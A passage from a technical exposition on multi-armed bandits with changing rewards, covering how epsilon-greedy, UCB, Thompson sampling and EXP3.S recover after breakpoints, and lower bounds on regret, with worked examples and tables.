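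A constant step size leaves permanent noise in the estimates. In the long run, an estimate with step size α is as noisy as a plain average of (2 − α)/α rewards, which is 19 rewards for α = 0.1. If each reward is 0 or 1 with roughly equal chances, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.11, too much to reliably separate two arms whose means differ by 0.1. With α = 0.01, the equivalent average covers 199 rewards and the standard deviation falls to about 0.035. But recovery on the earlier instance then takes 69 plays instead of seven, or about 1,380 rounds with ε = 0.1.

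Bandit feedback makes these errors last longer, because an arm with an unluckily low estimate keeps it until a random pick falls on that arm again. With a fixed α and noisy rewards, they can recur throughout the game and add a loss proportional to T. Preventing this requires reducing α for longer games, which slows recovery.

If the designer knows that the gap between two arms is Δ both before and after the change, they can compromise by setting the step size α to a small multiple of Δ²/ln T, which makes ranking errors rare. By a rough calculation, the best ε then gives a loss of order √(T ln T). If the gap is unknown, a step size that suits large gaps leads to ranking errors between arms that are close together, while one that suits small gaps makes the estimates adjust slowly after a large change.

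Noise also increases the exploration needed when nothing changes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* sets ε in proportion to T^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, to obtain a guarantee for all gaps at once, whereas the noiseless calculation above needed an ε of only order T^(−1/2). With the larger ε, random picks can add regret of up to order T^(2/3), the same rate as explore-then-commit with a well-chosen m.

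### Exploration and forgetting are separate requirements

On the instance with the improving arm, a learner needs both to explore and to forget. If it explores without forgetting, it ranks the wrong arm highest for about N rounds. A constant step size makes it forget, but without exploration it never plays arm 2 again after the initial trial, so its estimate of that arm stays at 0. In the 10,000-round example, a learner that forgets but doesn't explore would lose 1/2 in every round after the change, about 2,500 in total.

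When the favourite arm gets worse, forgetting old rewards can be enough, because the learner is already playing the arm that changed. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 for N rounds and then 0, while arm 2 always gives 1/2. With plain averages, the learner needs about N further rounds to switch, however much it explores. With α = 0.1, it switches after seven plays of arm 1, even if ε is 0.

A simulation by Daniëls and Goethals, in *Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits for News Recommendations*, fits this distinction. It modelled about a week on a news site with 300 articles, each available for three days. The learner recommended three articles at a time and recorded which ones the reader clicked. Most click rates were below 1 per cent, and rates tended to fall as articles aged. A low-traffic version had 100 recommendations every five minutes, and a high-traffic version had 1,000. Daniëls and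 Goethals tuned every algorithm on 15 runs, then measured its clicks over 100 new runs as a share of what a recommender given the true click rates would have obtained.

| | Low traffic | High traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages, no random exploration | 0.276 | 0.271 |
| Plain averages, epsilon-greedy | 0.511 | 0.659 |
| Constant step size, epsilon-greedy | 0.656 | 0.824 |
| Constant step size, no random exploration | 0.709 | 0.873 |

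With plain averages, random exploration at least roughly doubled the share of clicks. With a constant step size, the learner did better without it, probably because the favourite article on a news site usually gets worse, and this shows up in the clicks the learner already receives. Once the favourite's estimate falls below another article's, the learner switches to that article. On a site where old articles often became popular again, responding to the favourite's decline would not be enough.

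The gain in the last two rows comes from low starting estimates as well as the step size. In those runs, each new article started with an estimate below its expected click rate, so the learner recommended unproven articles less often. When the starting estimates were too high, epsilon-greedy with a constant step size scored 0.495 in the low-traffic version, slightly less than with plain averages, and 0.762 in the high-traffic version. Because the click rates drifted continually, these figures don't show how long recovery takes after a single abrupt change.

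A simulation from the travel company Booking.com comes closer to an abrupt change. In *Extending Open Bandit Pipeline to Simulate Industry Challenges*, van den Akker, Weber and colleagues (2022) made rewards depend on how well an arm matched the user, and shifted the matching rule between rounds 20,000 and 25,000. The new rule kept 30 per cent of its weight on the old one. They ran epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 alongside two forms of Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data so far, and LinUCB, an upper-confidence-bound method that uses information about the user.

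All four lost significant reward when the rule shifted, and none made up the loss within about the time it had taken to learn the original rule. In a second experiment, the environment alternated between two "seasons" every 5,000 rounds for 50,000 rounds, and performance settled below the level that Thompson sampling reached in an unchanging environment. Van den Akker and colleagues plot these results without giving recovery times. Recovery would be slow if 20,000 rounds of old data outweighed the new data, but they did not test this explanation by running a version that forgets old data.

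An algorithm can also schedule both remedies in advance. *On Abruptly-Changing and Slowly-Varying Multiarmed Bandit Problems* (2018) analyses one called LM-DSEE, which alternates between exploration and exploitation and has only a limited memory of past rewards. If the number of breakpoints grows no faster than T^ν, for some ν below 1, its regret is at most of order T^((1+ν)/2)·ln T. With a single breakpoint, ν is 0 and the bound is of order √T·ln T. The proof divides the game into epochs and bounds the loss separately for those that contain a breakpoint. There are at most as many of these epochs as breakpoints, and in the others the mean rewards stay constant while the algorithm explores and then exploits.

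## Upper confidence bounds can lock onto the wrong arm

Epsilon-greedy's random trials fall equally often on poor and promising arms. Upper confidence bound algorithms, or UCB, instead direct their trials towards arms whose value is still uncertain. After playing every arm once, UCB computes an index for each arm,

index of arm a = empirical mean of a + √(2 ln T / n),

where n is the number of times the learner has played arm a. It then plays the arm with the highest index and breaks ties at random.

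The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. If an arm's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and their distribution never changes, then after n plays the index is at least the arm's true mean with probability at least 1 − 1/T⁴. An arm can rank first because its average reward is high or because the learner has seldom tried it. If a seldom-tried arm gives low rewards, its bonus shrinks and the learner switches to another arm.

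UCB therefore explores more when the gap is smaller. With two arms, noiseless rewards and 10,000 rounds, it plays the worse arm about 17 times if the gap is 1, 62 times if it is 1/2, and 880 times if it is 0.1. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 plays it about 500 times in all three cases. A smaller gap takes more data to detect, but each play of the worse arm also loses less reward. Auer and his co-authors proved in 2002 that, for any fixed gap, UCB's regret in a stationary environment grows only as ln T. Unlike epsilon-greedy with fading exploration, UCB requires no information about the gap to achieve this.

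### A change that UCB handles well

UCB loses little reward on the instance where epsilon-greedy fails. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, while arm 2 gives 0 for 5,000 rounds and 1 for the next 5,000. UCB plays arm 2 only 59 times before the change. At the change, arm 2's index is 0.559 and stays fixed until UCB plays the arm again. Arm 1's index is 0.561 and falls slowly, because each play shrinks its bonus, until it drops below arm 2's index after 394 more rounds.

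The learner then tries arm 2 and receives a 1, which raises the arm's index to 0.571. It plays arm 2 again, and each additional 1 raises the index further. UCB recovers after about 390 rounds, whereas epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 needs about 5,000.

A single good reward kept the learner on arm 2, although the arm's empirical mean was still only 1/60. The learner can stay in the same way on an arm that has improved but is not the best, and Mendelson and Tadmor build their UCB instance on this effect.

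### The hard instance

For the first Kc rounds, every arm gives a reward of 0. After that, arm 1 gives 1 and every other arm gives Δ, a number between 0 and 1. The adversary chooses c and Δ in advance.

While all rewards are 0, an arm's index equals its bonus, which depends only on how often the learner has played that arm. Each play lowers the arm's index, so the learner plays each of the K arms once before it returns to any of them, and then repeats the cycle. After Kc rounds it has played each arm c times, and all the indices equal √(2 ln T/c). It has lost no reward so far, because all the arms were equally good.

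The learner now breaks a tie among K arms, and with probability 1 − 1/K it picks one that pays Δ. Call this arm 2. After x plays since the change,

index of arm 2 = Δx/(c + x) + √(2 ln T/(c + x)),

while the index of every untouched arm is still √(2 ln T/c). The learner stays with arm 2 as long as arm 2's index is the larger one. Rearranging the inequality gives the lock condition

Δ > √(2 ln T/c) · √(c + x) / (√(c + x) + √c).

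The fraction at the end starts just above 1/2 and rises towards 1 as x grows, but never reaches it. So Δ = √(2 ln T/c) satisfies the condition for every x, however long the game lasts.

With this choice, the untouched arms have an index of exactly Δ. Arm 2's mean climbs from 0 towards Δ while its bonus falls from Δ towards 0. If u stands for √(c/(c + x)), the sum of the two is

index of arm 2 = Δ(1 + u − u²),

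which is larger than Δ whenever u lies strictly between 0 and 1. The index peaks at 1.25Δ after 3c plays and then sinks back towards Δ without ever getting there. The learner never tries arm 1 again.

If the tie-break happens to pick arm 1, the learner stays on arm 1 for the same reason and loses nothing. The expected regret is therefore

(1 − 1/K) · (T − Kc) · (1 − Δ), with Δ = √(2 ln T/c).

The factor 1 − 1/K comes from the random tie-break. If the learner broke ties by a fixed rule, the adversary could put the best reward on an arm that the rule doesn't select, and the learner would be certain to lock onto the wrong arm.

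### Choosing c

A larger c allows a smaller Δ, which raises the loss per round after the change, but it also lengthens the harmless phase before the change. Mendelson and Tadmor show that the best c lies between (βT/2K)^(2/3) and (βT/K)^(2/3), where β = √(2 ln T).

For two arms and T = 10,000, that range runs from 486 to 772. With c = 600, the rewards change after 1,200 rounds, and Δ is 4.292/√600, or about 0.175. If the tie-break picks the wrong arm, the learner loses about 0.825 in each of the remaining 8,800 rounds, or about 7,260 in total. Otherwise it loses nothing, so its expected regret is about 3,600. Using the exact optimum, c = 520, raises the expected regret by less than ten.

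As T grows, both Δ and the share of rounds before the change shrink in proportion to (K ln T/T)^(1/3). With two arms and a million rounds, the best c gives an expected regret of about 46 per cent of T, compared with 36 per cent for 10,000 rounds. For longer games, this share approaches 1 − 1/K, which is no better than random choice.

### Two versions of the theorem

In the revised version of their paper, Mendelson and Tadmor state that UCB's worst-case regret with at most one breakpoint is above 0.3(1 − 1/K)T if T is greater than 32K ln T. This condition holds from about 380 rounds for two arms and from about 2,500 for ten. An argument based on infrequent sampling alone gives a weaker lower bound on UCB's regret, of order T/ln T.

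The first version had a much smaller constant, 0.07, under the weaker condition that T is greater than 4K ln T. It used the same instance, but the last step of its proof wrongly bounded Δ by (K ln T/T)^(1/3), when the chosen range for c only guarantees (4K ln T/T)^(1/3). When T is close to 4K ln T, the correct expression is close to 1, so the bound on regret is close to zero and the 0.07 doesn't follow. Under the stronger condition, the phase before the change takes up less than 39.7 per cent of the game and Δ is below 0.5. The remaining factors, 0.603 and 0.5, multiply to just over 0.3.

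### Why more exploration does not easily break the lock

After the lock, the learner gets no observations of arm 1, so infrequent sampling is part of the problem, but old observations also contribute. Suppose the learner in the 10,000-round example must play arm 1 once every 100 rounds. The first forced play returns a 1 and raises arm 1's index from 0.1752 to 0.1767. Arm 2's index is already higher by then, so the learner goes back to arm 2. Arm 1 needs about 30 forced plays, or about 3,000 rounds, to outweigh its 600 zeros. A learner without those zeros would have preferred arm 1 after a single play.

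A larger bonus doesn't remove the problem either. If the designer doubles the bonus, the adversary needs a larger Δ and a longer first phase, and the expected regret in the example falls from about 3,600 to about 2,900. But the learner also explores more when nothing changes, and at a gap of 1/2 it plays the worse arm about 214 times instead of 62. The derivation works for any constant multiple of the bonus, so regret remains linear. A bonus large enough to prevent the lock would have to grow roughly as fast as √(T/K), and the learner would then spread its plays almost evenly over the arms even in a stationary environment.

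### UCB without a known horizon

A common variant of UCB replaces ln T in the bonus with ln t, where t is the current round, so it doesn't need to know T. While an arm goes unpulled, its index now rises slowly. In an infinite game, the learner therefore eventually returns to every arm, which seems to fix the lock.

Mendelson and Tadmor show that it isn't one within T rounds. In this variant, the learner stays with arm 2 in round t as long as

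Δx/(c + x) > √(2 ln t) · (1/√c − 1/√(c + x)).

The left side is the increase in arm 2's mean since the change, and the right side is how much its bonus has fallen relative to the untouched arms. The round number t appears only on the right side, which is never larger than in the version that knows T because ln t is at most ln T. An instance that locks the original algorithm onto the wrong arm for T rounds therefore locks this one too, and the regret bound is the same.

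The variant eventually escapes. If the example with c = 600 continued past round 10,000, the learner would try arm 1 again at about round 65,000, and one reward of 1 would then keep it there. This doesn't improve the worst-case regret, because for a game of 65,000 rounds the adversary would choose a larger c and a smaller Δ.

### Does the lock depend on noiseless rewards and exact ties?

The instance is artificial in two respects. Its rewards have no noise, and the change comes when all the indices are exactly equal.

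Noisy rewards make the lock much less likely. Suppose that after the change arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.175 and 0 otherwise, instead of exactly 0.175 each time. If its first play gives 0, its index drops below arm 1's. The learner then tries arm 1, receives a 1 and stays with it. By a rough calculation, the chance of locking onto the wrong arm falls from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent, and the expected regret from about 3,600 to about 500.

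But an adversary who expects noise can choose a different Δ. If arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 after the change, the first play succeeds half the time, and after that the lock almost always holds. The chance of a wrong lock is then about 25 per cent. The learner loses 1/2 per round when this happens, so the expected regret is about 1,100 in the 10,000-round example and approaches T/8 in longer games. Noise reduces the regret, but it still grows linearly with T.

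UCB can also lock onto the wrong arm without exact ties. In the instance that UCB handled well, arm 1's reward stayed at 0.5 while arm 2's rose from 0 to 1 after 5,000 rounds. UCB found the improvement because arm 1's index kept falling until arm 2's was higher. If arm 1's reward also rises at that moment, from 0.5 to 0.6, its estimated mean rises faster than its bonus shrinks, so its index goes up. The learner never tries arm 2 again and loses 0.4 in each of the last 5,000 rounds. The total loss is 2,000, about ten times what it was when arm 1 stayed at 0.5. With random 0/1 rewards of the same means, the outcome would usually be the same.

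This could happen at a news site on a busy day, when every headline gets more clicks and one that the learner rarely shows gets far more. The learner's estimate for the headline it shows most often rises, which makes it less likely to test the others.

UCB is also slow to adapt when the arm it plays most gets worse, although it does not lock onto that arm. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 for 5,000 rounds and 0 afterwards, while arm 2 always gives 1/2. UCB tries arm 2 again 12 rounds after the change. But the 4,941 rewards from before the change keep arm 1's average high, so UCB continues to play both arms and chooses arm 1 in about 3,700 of the last 5,000 rounds.

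The table compares these cases for two arms, noiseless rewards and 10,000 rounds. The entries are calculated from the UCB rule with known T.

| Change | Response of UCB | Expected regret after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected arm rises from 0 to 1, favourite stays at 0.5 | Switches after about 390 rounds | 200 |
| Favourite falls from 1 to 0, other arm stays at 0.5 | Shifts gradually to the other arm | 1,860 |
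| Neglected arm rises from 0 to 1, favourite rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | Never tries the neglected arm again | 2,000 |
| Tied arms rise from 0, one to 1 and the other to 0.175 | Locks onto the worse arm half the time | 3,600 |

The change in the last row comes after 1,200 rounds and the others come after 5,000, so the loss in that row also reflects the longer time left after the change.

### A simulation with two changes

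In 2008, Garivier and Moulines simulated a bandit problem with three arms, 10,000 rounds, and rewards of 0 or 1. Arm 1 gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 throughout, and arm 2 with probability 0.3. Arm 3's probability started at 0.4, rose to 0.9 in round 3,000, and returned to 0.4 in round 5,000. The best choice was therefore arm 1, then arm 3, then arm 1 again.

Garivier and Moulines tested UCB-1, the variant that uses ln t, with a bonus half the size of the one above. They compared it with two versions of UCB that forget old rewards and with EXP3.S, which chooses arms at random with weights based on past rewards. UCB-1 did best at first and reacted very quickly to the change in round 3,000. They explain that it had played arm 3 so little that the arm's confidence interval was still very wide. After round 5,000, UCB-1 took a very long time to play arm 1 again. The two forgetting versions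 lost much less time at the changes and soon concentrated on the best arm.

UCB-1 was slow to return to arm 1 because arm 3's earlier rewards kept its index high. By a rough calculation, UCB-1 had played arm 3 about 200 times before its rise and about 2,000 times during it, so the arm's empirical mean in round 5,000 was about 0.85. Arm 1's index was about 0.54. With new rewards averaging 0.4, arm 3's index would need more than 5,000 rounds to fall to that level, longer than the rest of the game. The error lost little reward in this case, since arm 3 averaged only 0.1 less per round than arm 1. The loss per round would have been five times as large if arm 3 had fallen to 0.

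In a second experiment, one arm's success probability stayed at 0.5 while the other's moved smoothly up and down between 0.1 and 0.9. UCB-1 failed to identify the current best arm, while the forgetting versions tracked the cycle.

These simulations support the finding that UCB is slow to abandon a favourite that has got worse. They don't test whether UCB can lock onto the wrong arm, because the favourite did not improve when arm 3 improved in round 3,000. How often UCB would lock in practice depends on how often a change improves several arms together, which the simulations don't address.

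### Thompson sampling after a change

Thompson sampling explores by drawing at random from its beliefs instead of adding a bonus. For rewards of 0 or 1, the usual version describes each arm by a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number of ones) and 1 + (number of zeros). Each round, it draws one value from each arm's distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), the algorithm keeps sampling every arm that could plausibly be the best and shifts away from those that are extremely unlikely to be.

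This makes the learner slow to retest an arm with a bad record. Suppose arm 1 returns 1 half the time and arm 2 always returns 0. Once the estimate of arm 1 has settled near 1/2, a draw for arm 2 after z zeros exceeds that estimate with probability about 1/2^(z+1). The learner collects 11 zeros from arm 2 in about 4,100 rounds on average. If arm 2 then starts to return 1 every time, the learner needs about another 4,100 rounds on average to try it once. After that first success, a draw for arm 2 still beats 1/2 only about once in 585 rounds.

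The proven guarantees for plain Thompson sampling concern stationary environments. *Efficient and Adaptive Posterior Sampling Algorithms for Bandits* (2024) cites upper and lower bounds of order √(KT ln K) on the worst-case regret of a version with normal distributions, which is close to the stationary benchmark. Mendelson and Tadmor's theorems don't cover Thompson sampling. Garivier and Moulines note that their lower bound also holds for randomised algorithms, so a version of Thompson sampling with logarithmic regret in a stationary environment can lose at least order T/ln T when there are breakpoints. Neither result establishes whether Thompson sampling's worst-case regret is linear, as UCB's is.

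The positive results under change are for modified versions:

- Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*, prove a bound of order √(ΓT ln T) for fixed gaps if the algorithm uses only recent rewards. They also correct errors in an earlier analysis.
- *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) gives old rewards less weight. If the number of breakpoints grows no faster than T^ν, for some ν between 0 and 1, its bound is of order T^((1+ν)/2)·ln²T.
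- Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, assume that the learner knows the random process by which the environment changes. Regret is then at most of order √(ST), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of times the best arm changes. This is an average over the environments that the process generates, so it doesn't protect a learner that wrongly assumes nothing will change.

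The evidence that plain Thompson sampling recovers badly comes mainly from simulations. Fiandri and colleagues ran one with ten arms, 50,000 rounds and three changes of the best arm, averaged over 50 runs. Plain Thompson sampling had the lowest regret until the first change because it was the only algorithm that used its whole history. It performed poorly after that change and worse after each later one. The sliding-window version had the lowest regret from about round 12,000. In the four-armed simulations of *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017), the average regret per round of plain Thompson sampling also kept growing, while that of discounted versions stayed low.

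But forgetting does not always help. *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (Gulati, Wang and Au, 2026) compares three forms of Thompson sampling. One kept its full history. Another gave weight to a short-memory estimate as soon as recent rewards disagreed with the long record. The third did so only after a statistical test found strong evidence of a change. The table shows average regret per round.

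| | 16,380 simulated changing environments | 4,500 runs on environments from earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.049 | 0.216 |
| Forgets on any disagreement | 0.054 | 0.141 |
| Forgets only after strong evidence | 0.039 | 0.153 |

The version that forgot most readily did slightly worse than the one that never forgot in the first set, but it did best in the second. The test limits how often the algorithm departs from its full history when nothing has changed, but Gulati and colleagues have no regret guarantee for changing environments. The algorithm also has no forced exploration, so a changed arm may go unplayed for too long to produce the evidence the test requires.

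## The loss that no algorithm can avoid

The linear losses in the previous sections are specific to particular algorithms. An older argument shows how much a change can make any algorithm lose. It relies on infrequent sampling, since a good algorithm goes for long stretches without playing an inferior arm.

### A change that the learner does not see

Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2 and arm 2 always gives 0. Each play of arm 2 loses 1/2, so a good algorithm makes few of them. Those plays divide the game into stretches in which the algorithm plays only arm 1, and at least one stretch must be long. The adversary raises arm 2's reward to 1 at the start of the longest stretch. Arm 1 still gives 1/2, so the algorithm receives the same rewards as it would have without the change and makes the same choices. It plays arm 1 until the stretch ends and loses 1/2 in every round.

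Mendelson and Tadmor illustrate the argument with UCB. When nothing changes, UCB plays arm 2 about 8 ln T times, so the longest stretch without arm 2 lasts at least of order T/ln T rounds. In a game of a million rounds, UCB plays that arm 109 times, so at least one stretch is longer than 9,000 rounds. If a change comes at the start of that stretch, UCB loses more than 4,500, compared with about 55 when nothing changes.

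The argument also covers algorithms that choose at random. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) gives a short proof that every algorithm loses at least √T/4 on some instance with at most one breakpoint. The proof divides the game into √T blocks of √T rounds and uses n for the expected number of plays of arm 2 when nothing changes.

- If n is at least √T/2, the adversary changes nothing. The algorithm loses 1/2 on each play of arm 2, or at least √T/4 in total.
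- If n is less than √T/2, there is a block in which the algorithm plays arm 2 less than half a time on average. The probability that it plays arm 2 there at all is then below 1/2. The adversary raises arm 2's reward to 1 at the start of this block. With probability above 1/2, the algorithm misses the change for √T rounds and loses 1/2 in each, so its expected loss is again at least √T/4.

For a million rounds, √T/4 is 250. The proof needs neither noise nor small gaps.

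Changing the block length shows that an algorithm with less regret in the stationary environment can lose more after a change. If each block lasts T/(2n) rounds, some block has at most 0.5 expected plays of arm 2, and a change at the start of that block causes a loss of at least T/(8n). The regret when nothing changes, R₀, is n/2 here, so the loss after the change is at least T/(16R₀).

### The same trade-off with noisy rewards

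Garivier and Moulines proved a trade-off of this kind for noisy rewards. Noise helps the adversary, because the algorithm can play the improved arm a few times and still not detect the improvement.

Their construction starts from a stationary environment in which arm 1 is the best and arm K, whose rewards come from a distribution P, is worse by a gap Δ. They divide the game into periods of τ rounds and pick one period at random. During that period, arm K's rewards come from a distribution Q, whose mean is higher than arm 1's by δ. Afterwards the rewards come from P again, so the instance has two breakpoints.

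How many plays of arm K it takes to notice the change depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions,

D(P; Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln( P(x)/Q(x) ).

This is the average evidence that one reward drawn from P provides for P over Q, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical. If P gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and Q with probability 0.6, the divergence is 0.2 · ln 1.5, or about 0.081. Evidence from independent rewards adds up, so about 12 plays bring the total to 1. When the total is much less than 1, the two distributions are hard to tell apart.

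Only plays of arm K during the chosen period provide any evidence, because everything else is the same in both environments. Write α for D(P; Q) and n for the expected number of plays of arm K in the stationary environment. An average period contains nτ/T of them, which gives a total divergence of αnτ/T. The adversary can therefore make τ about as long as T/(αn) before the evidence becomes strong. Until then the algorithm behaves almost as if nothing had changed, and it loses δ in most rounds of the period. Since n is at most R₀/Δ, its average regret R₁ over the possible positions of the change satisfies

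R₁ ≥ C · T/R₀,

where C is proportional to δΔ/α. The theorem requires n to lie between 64/(9α) and T/(4α). The paper gives C as (32/27) · δΔ/α, but two steps of the proof each drop a factor of 2, and redoing them gives about 8/27 when the algorithm plays arm K in only a small share of the rounds.

If arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.5 and arm K's reward probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the corrected C is about 0.037. Smaller gaps barely change C, because halving both gaps divides δΔ by four and the divergence by about four, as similar distributions take more plays to distinguish. In the noiseless example, one play reveals the change, so the divergence is infinite and C is 0. The proof by Wei and colleagues covers that case, because the algorithm still has to make that one play.

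A version with an explicit constant appears in the textbook *Bandit Algorithms* by Lattimore and Szepesvári. Jones, Brennan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means*, a set of course notes, go through its proof for two arms and normally distributed rewards with variance 1. The adversary finds a period in which the algorithm rarely plays arm 2 and raises that arm's mean until the total divergence reaches 1. At that level, any rule for telling the two environments apart has error probabilities that sum to at least 1/(2e), or about 18 per cent. With nearly that probability, the algorithm plays the improved arm in less than half of the period. For large enough T, this gives

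R₁ ≥ T/(22R₀)

on an instance with at most two breakpoints, whose gap never falls below the original Δ.

### Numbers for a million rounds

If R₀ grows only as ln T, as it does for UCB at a fixed gap, the inequality implies that R₁ is at least of order T/ln T. Because the product of R₀ and R₁ is at least T/22, no algorithm can keep both below √(T/22), which is about 213 for a million rounds.

| Regret when nothing changes | Unavoidable worst-case regret with two breakpoints |
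|---|---|
| 20 | 2,273 |
| 55 | 826 |
| 100 | 455 |
| 213 | 213 |
| 1,000 | 45 |

The second row shows (2/Δ) ln T for a gap of 1/2, the long-run rate of the best algorithms that don't know the gap. All these figures are small compared with a million. The bound rules out logarithmic regret under change, but it allows regret well below linear.

In a stationary bandit, the unavoidable regret grows as ln T when the gap is fixed and as √T in the worst case over all gaps. Garivier and Moulines point out that breakpoints remove this difference, because their lower bound is of order √T even when the gaps stay fixed.

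By the same inequality, an algorithm that guarantees regret of at most c√T with two breakpoints must have R₀ of at least √T/(22c). Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) conclude in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* that an algorithm with the best worst-case rate under change loses at least order √T on every two-armed stationary problem, including the easy ones.

### More breakpoints

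Γ breakpoints divide the game into N = Γ + 1 stationary segments. Wei and colleagues extend their block argument by splitting the game into N/2 intervals of 2T/N rounds. The adversary makes at most one change inside each interval and resets the rewards between intervals. Any algorithm loses at least √(2T/N)/4 in each interval, so its total loss is at least √(2NT)/8. With 100 segments and a million rounds, this lower bound is about 1,770.

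*A Near-Optimal Change-Detection Based Algorithm for Piecewise-Stationary Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2019) gives a bound of order √(NKT), which, unlike the previous bound, depends on the number of arms, K. The paper mainly concerns learners that play several arms at once, but the bound also holds for learners that play one at a time. In each segment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε and all others with probability 1/2. At each breakpoint the adversary draws a new best arm at random from the other K − 1. With two arms, the new best arm would always be the other one, so the theorem requires at least three. It also requires T to be at least about 3.5N(K − 1)²/K.

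The rate follows from the stationary benchmark. What the learner finds out in one segment hardly helps in the next, so each of the N segments is a new stationary problem with T/N rounds and regret of order √(KT/N). The total regret is then of order √(NKT). For ten arms and a million rounds, √(NKT) is about 3,160 without breakpoints, 4,470 with one and 31,600 with 99, ignoring the constant factor.

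The first breakpoint raises this bound only by a factor of √2 if the adversary can choose tiny gaps, but it raises the best possible rate from ln T to √T if the gaps are fixed.

### EXP3.S comes close to the bound

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced EXP3.S, which nearly attains these rates. It gives each arm a weight w, which starts at 1, and has two parameters, γ and α. If W is the sum of the weights, each round has three steps, which Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-Stationary Rewards*, write out as follows:

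1. Play each arm with probability p = (1 − γ)·w/W + γ/K.
2. Divide the reward received by the probability p of the arm played, and call the result r̂. For the other arms, r̂ is 0.
3. Replace each arm's weight by w · exp(γr̂/K) + (eα/K)·W.

The division in step 2 makes up for rare plays. If the algorithm plays an arm once in 100 rounds, each reward from that arm counts 100 times as much, so the estimates are right on average.

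The term γ/K in step 1 guarantees each arm a minimum chance of being played, and the last term in step 3 gives each arm a small share of the total weight in every round. Without the second term, a bad arm's share would keep shrinking for as long as the arm stayed bad, and would take a correspondingly long time to recover after the arm improved. With the usual choice α = 1/T, no arm's share can fall below about 1/(KT). An improved arm's weight then grows exponentially from at least that level, so the time it needs to recover depends on ln(KT) and not on how long the arm was bad.

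In the two-armed example, with a million rounds and the parameters tuned for one breakpoint, γ is about 0.0045. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, arm 2's weight catches up with arm 1's about 5,400 rounds after the change, whether the change comes after 100,000 rounds or 500,000. Epsilon-greedy with plain averages would need about 100,000 rounds in the first case and 500,000 in the second.

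Garivier and Moulines give the guarantee for EXP3.S as

R(T) ≤ 2√(e − 1) · √( KT(Γ ln(KT) + e) ).

For ten arms, a million rounds and one breakpoint, the right side is about 36,000, or 3.6 per cent of T, while explore-then-commit loses at least 900,000 in the worst case. With nine breakpoints, the guarantee rises to about 101,000. Apart from constants, the guarantee exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of √(ln(KT)).

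The proof doesn't assume that rewards follow any statistical law. It compares the algorithm with any sequence of arms that switches at most Γ times. The designer must know Γ to choose γ, though some later algorithms avoid this requirement. According to Jones and colleagues, the regret bound for EXP3.S without this knowledge grows in proportion to Γ instead of √Γ.

### Infrequent sampling and belief inertia

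The general lower bound depends only on an algorithm's regret when nothing changes, so it applies to every algorithm but can be weak for a particular one. The next table compares it with the bounds that Mendelson and Tadmor derive from belief inertia, for two arms and a million rounds. The third column is T/(8n), where n is the number of plays of arm 2, given in the second column.

| Algorithm | Plays of arm 2 when the rewards stay at 1/2 and 0 | Loss guaranteed by infrequent sampling | Loss guaranteed by belief inertia |
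|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit, m = 100 | 100 | 1,250 | 999,900 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | about 50,000 | 2.5 | 125,000 |
| UCB | 109 | about 1,150 | 150,000 |

The difference is clearest for epsilon-greedy. It tries arm 2 every 20 rounds on average, so no change stays hidden for long, and an argument about hidden changes says almost nothing about it. Its loss comes from old zeros that outweigh the new rewards. Mendelson and Tadmor make the same criticism of the Garivier–Moulines bound, which they call informative only for algorithms that do exceptionally well in stationary environments. (They restate it as order 1/R₀, without the factor T, which must be a slip, since their own UCB example gives T/ln T.)

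For UCB, though, the two arguments are closer than the table suggests. The figure of 1,150 depends only on how often UCB plays arm 2, and UCB makes most of those plays early. By direct calculation, it plays arm 2 for the 108th time near round 414,000 and not again until about round 819,000. If the arm's reward rises to 1 just after the 108th play, UCB loses about 202,000, a fifth of the maximum. A single reward of 1 would have been enough to make UCB switch to arm 2, so it doesn't have to outweigh old observations of the arm here. The wait was far shorter in the earlier 10,000-round example, but it grows quickly with the length of the game.

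The variant of UCB that uses ln t has the same weakness. It plays arm 2 about 8 ln t times in the first t rounds, so it plays it only about 8 ln 2 times, or five or six, in the second half of the game, however long the game is. At least one gap between those plays must take up a fixed share of T. Considering when an algorithm samples, as well as how often, therefore shows that infrequent sampling alone can produce linear regret. Mendelson and Tadmor's instance is even more damaging.

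EXP3.S avoids linear regret in all three cases. No lower bound on regret that holds for every algorithm can be much above √(NKT).

### Many small changes

Counting breakpoints treats a change of 0.01 like a change of 1. Besbes and colleagues limit the total amount of change instead. Their variation is

V = Σₜ maxₐ | μ(a, t + 1) − μ(a, t) |,

with the sum running over t = 1, …, T − 1. If two arms swap rewards of 0 and 1 once, V is 1. A hundred changes of 0.01 also add up to 1.

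When V is limited, the unavoidable regret is of order (KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). It therefore grows as T^(2/3) if V stays constant as T grows, compared with √T if the number of breakpoints stays constant. The proof divides the game into batches of B rounds and picks a new best arm at random for each batch. That arm's advantage is about 1/√B, which is too small to detect reliably within a batch.

- Each batch costs about B · 1/√B = √B, so the T/B batches together cost about T/√B.
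- Each change uses up about 1/√B of the budget, so all of them use about T/B^(3/2).

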